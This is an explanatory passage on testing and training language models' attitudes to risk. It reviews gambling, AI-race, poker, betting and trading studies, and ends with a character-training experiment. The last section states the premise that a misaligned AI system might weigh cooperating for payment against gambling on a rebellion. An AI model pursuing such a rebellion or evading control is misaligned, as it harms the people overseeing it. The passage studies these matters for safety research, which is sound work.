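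A tester needs about 400 answers per condition to reliably tell a 50 percent gambling rate from a 60 percent one. With only 100, a model that gambles half the time will often appear to gamble anywhere from 40 to 60 percent of the time. The answers should cover many wordings and option orders, since repeating one question may only show how the model reacts to that question.

### Reward, instructions or imitation

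Reward training, the instructions in a prompt and the human writing used in pretraining can all lead a model to the same gamble.

To show that a reward caused a model to gamble, a developer can train copies of the model that differ only in their reward, as in the 0-or-19 experiment proposed earlier, and then give them the same new questions. If copies trained on a threshold reward gamble more even when told that the reward is proportional, they have learned a general disposition. If they gamble more only on questions like those in training, the habit is narrower.

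Testers can check whether the instructions cause the gambling by removing any goal, role or talk of winning from the prompt. If the model then stops gambling, the prompt was at least part of the cause.

Imitation is harder to rule out as a cause of gambling, because human writing includes many gamblers who chase their losses. Testing the model from before reward training helps, since the reward can't have caused gambling that was already there. It also helps to present the same odds in an unfamiliar setting, such as choosing seed for a farm, instead of a casino. If the gambling stops, the model was probably copying how people behave in casino stories.

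Someone who can only query a finished commercial model can change the prompt and the scenario, but can't compare versions from before and after training. Tests of such models can therefore show that they gamble without showing that a reward caused the gambling.

### Slot machines and losing investments

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each round had a 30 percent chance of paying three times the stake and otherwise paid nothing, so a $10 bet lost $1 on average. A model started with $100 and could stop at any time. With the odds stated, the best policy was to stop immediately.

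When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of its games. When models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5 to 72 percent. Part of that gap is mechanical, because going broke takes at least ten losses at $10 a bet but can take only one at $100. The researchers therefore ran another test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, giving it a little more freedom each time.

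| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Model picks a stake up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a stake up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Model picks a stake up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

Bankruptcy was much more common when the model could change its bet after a loss than when its bet was fixed. But a model that loses $70 of its $100 can't place another $70 bet, so the fixed-bet rule may have ended some games by itself. In a related comparison, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of its fixed-bet games and Google's Gemma-2-9B in only 21, so the rule also affected whether they played.

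In a second task, models could leave safely or take one of three gambles that lost money on average. The gambles with the highest and lowest variance had the same expected loss, so this task gives cleaner evidence about whether models prefer variance. Asking models to set their own profit goal raised the share of choices going to the highest-variance gamble from 26–32 percent to 38–42 percent, and raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent. Telling models to maximize their reward had no such effect.

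A profit goal resembles a threshold reward, which can make it right to take a gamble that loses money on average, as it did for the roulette player who needed $1,000. With a real threshold, a player also has a point at which to stop. But models with goals raised their target during play in about half of their games, so the goal seems to have encouraged gambling without limiting it.

Instructing models to maximize expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and variable betting, so the gap depends partly on instructions. Showing API models an example game with rising bets increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. This is evidence against simple copying from the prompt as the cause, but not against habits absorbed in pretraining. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the bankruptcy rates may not apply to newer ones.

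### Development races

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models on a game in which companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which advances it by 1, or Unsafe, which advances it by 1.5 and pays more right away. The race ends at random after at least five rounds. The leader wins a prize of 100 but loses everything with a probability equal to a maximum risk times the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe. A company that finishes behind keeps its small earnings from each round without this risk.

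Counting Unsafe choices doesn't show how well a model plays. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the only rival always chooses Safe.

| Unsafe rounds | Chance of losing everything | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied race) | 0% | 59 |
| 1 | 10% | 99 |
| 9 | 90% | 12 |

Playing one Unsafe round breaks the tie at little risk, while playing nine gives up most of the prize's expected value. But when the maximum risk is 10 percent, one and nine Unsafe rounds are worth almost the same, about 109.

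In an earlier experiment with people, exploratory analyses linked later Unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, being ahead or behind, and the player's own first choice. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play differed in how they responded to these factors. In races with three to five companies, the link between rank and Unsafe play depended on the model and the personality described in the prompt, so there is no general rule that language models gamble when behind.

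Some choices may not have reflected strategy, because models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or relabeling the two actions could change how they played later, even though the rules stayed the same. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

### Poker tables

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play simulated no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself and another 30 at tables with the other five models. The researchers recorded how often each model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised before the first shared cards appeared.

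The most cautious models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, entered about 18 to 23 percent of hands when playing against copies of themselves, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent. The differences between models were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 entered even more hands and Gemini fewer, so opponents also affected the measurements.

Another experiment raised the compulsory bets from 10 chips to as many as 200 while every player kept a starting stack of 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini barely changed. When only one player had a smaller stack, most models played more cautiously, unlike the trailing contestants who gambled to catch up.

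These styles of play are consistent, but they don't show which models take bad risks. GPT-5.4 won 31 percent of hands at mixed tables and Gemini won 8 percent, so entering more hands may have been the better strategy, though a player can win many small pots and lose the big ones. To identify bad risks, a tester would need to compare each decision with a strong poker program's choice in the same situation.

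### Betting on a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated bankroll to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write their own prediction programs. Their reward on each match day was the change in the logarithm of their bankroll, a concave payoff that makes losing everything infinitely bad.

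The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays a profit of r for each dollar staked, the best fraction of the bankroll to stake is

(r × p − (1 − p))/r

Suppose a bet returns a $2 profit for each dollar staked if it wins, and a model estimates a 40 percent chance of winning. The Kelly formula recommends staking 10 percent of the bankroll. If the true chance is 35 percent, the bet still gains 5 cents per dollar on average, but the right stake is only 2.5 percent. A model that keeps staking 10 percent loses about half a percent of its bankroll per bet over the long run. Overestimating a real advantage can therefore look like risk-seeking.

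Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor predictions, since every model's probabilities were less accurate than the market's on the bets it placed. The odds also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 percent.

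Poor bet sizing made the losses worse. In nine runs, the model used no principled rule for how much to bet. In seven, it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 accidentally staked 98 percent of its remaining money on a single match after repeated tool-call errors.

A model with no advantage over the market should bet as little as possible. The rules required at least one bet per match day but allowed bets of a penny, and one run of GPT-5.4 switched to this minimum after finding that it couldn't beat the odds. The other models' failure to do the same is better evidence of overconfidence than of risk-seeking. All 25 runs covered the same season, so they are weak evidence of how the models would rank in another one.

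### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, had eight models trade in real time instead of on historical data. Business Standard reported in May 2026 that each model received $10,000 in each of four contests and traded US technology shares for two weeks. Together the models lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable.

In one contest, models could see how their rivals were doing. Grok 4.20 achieved the best result of the series there with only 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. The contests can't show that seeing a ranking makes some models reckless.

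*Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a high school research project by Lu and Wang, describes the instructions given to models in trading contests. In the rival-aware contest, models knew their rank and had the goal of finishing first, so either could have caused any change in their behavior. Another contest required them to trade with 10 or 20 times their own money. At 20 times, a 5 percent fall wipes out the whole stake, so large losses in that contest partly reflect its rules.

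The outcomes also don't measure risk directly. Frequent trades can be small, and a profit may come from a huge gamble that paid off. Each model has only one result per contest, so luck could explain much of the difference. The 32 results aren't independent either, because the models were trading similar shares.

A better experiment would run many copies of each model on the same market data and instructions. Half would see a randomly assigned rank, and half would see none. The researchers would compare the copies' borrowing and volatility before looking at their profits. To test the effect of the goal, they would repeat the experiment with and without an instruction to finish first.

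### Training a cautious character

A developer can try to train a model's attitude to risk as well as measure it. Dhoot and colleagues did this in September 2026 because a risk-averse misaligned AI system might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. They wrote a "constitution," a set of first-person statements that describe a cautious character and give the exponential utility function introduced earlier. In one statement, the character says it is not timid and accepts clearly worthwhile risks.

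Training then worked as follows:

1. The model being trained, called the student, answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions in areas such as personal finance and computing budgets.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, called the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt and calculated how likely it would have been to write each part of the student's answer.
3. Training moved the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so that the student would behave as if it had the constitution in its own prompt.

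The 960 training situations included no two-option menus with numerical probabilities, so the students had not seen that format in training when they were tested on it. The researchers trained four models, from 9 billion to 31 billion parameters, with twelve versions of the constitution, and compared them with models trained on the test format.

Both Gemma students came close to matching their prompted teachers. Their caution carried over to much larger sums and to computing time, and less strongly to saving lives and to users' money. The weaker effect on users' money may be partly intended, since under the constitution the model should follow users' own risk preferences with their money. The two Qwen students improved much less on the standard questions.

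The results differed when the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the decision in a larger task or describing probabilities in words. On these tests, the best Qwen students chose the option recommended by the utility function 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the models trained on the standard format. Among the Gemma models, those trained on the standard format did as well as the students or better. Choosing the best of twelve students also makes character training look better than it is, because some students would do better than others by luck.

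On gambles close to the break-even point, the larger Gemma student was too cautious every time. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, though the constitution didn't include this preference. Dhoot and colleagues trained control models with risk-neutral and risk-seeking constitutions, and with one about an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection. Controls like these help separate the effect of the message about risk from the effect of this kind of training in general.

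The tests mostly involved hypothetical choices with no real money at stake. They also didn't measure whether the cautious character would persist after later training on a threshold reward. A developer could test that by giving cautious and ordinary copies of a model the same threshold training, then comparing their choices under a proportional reward.
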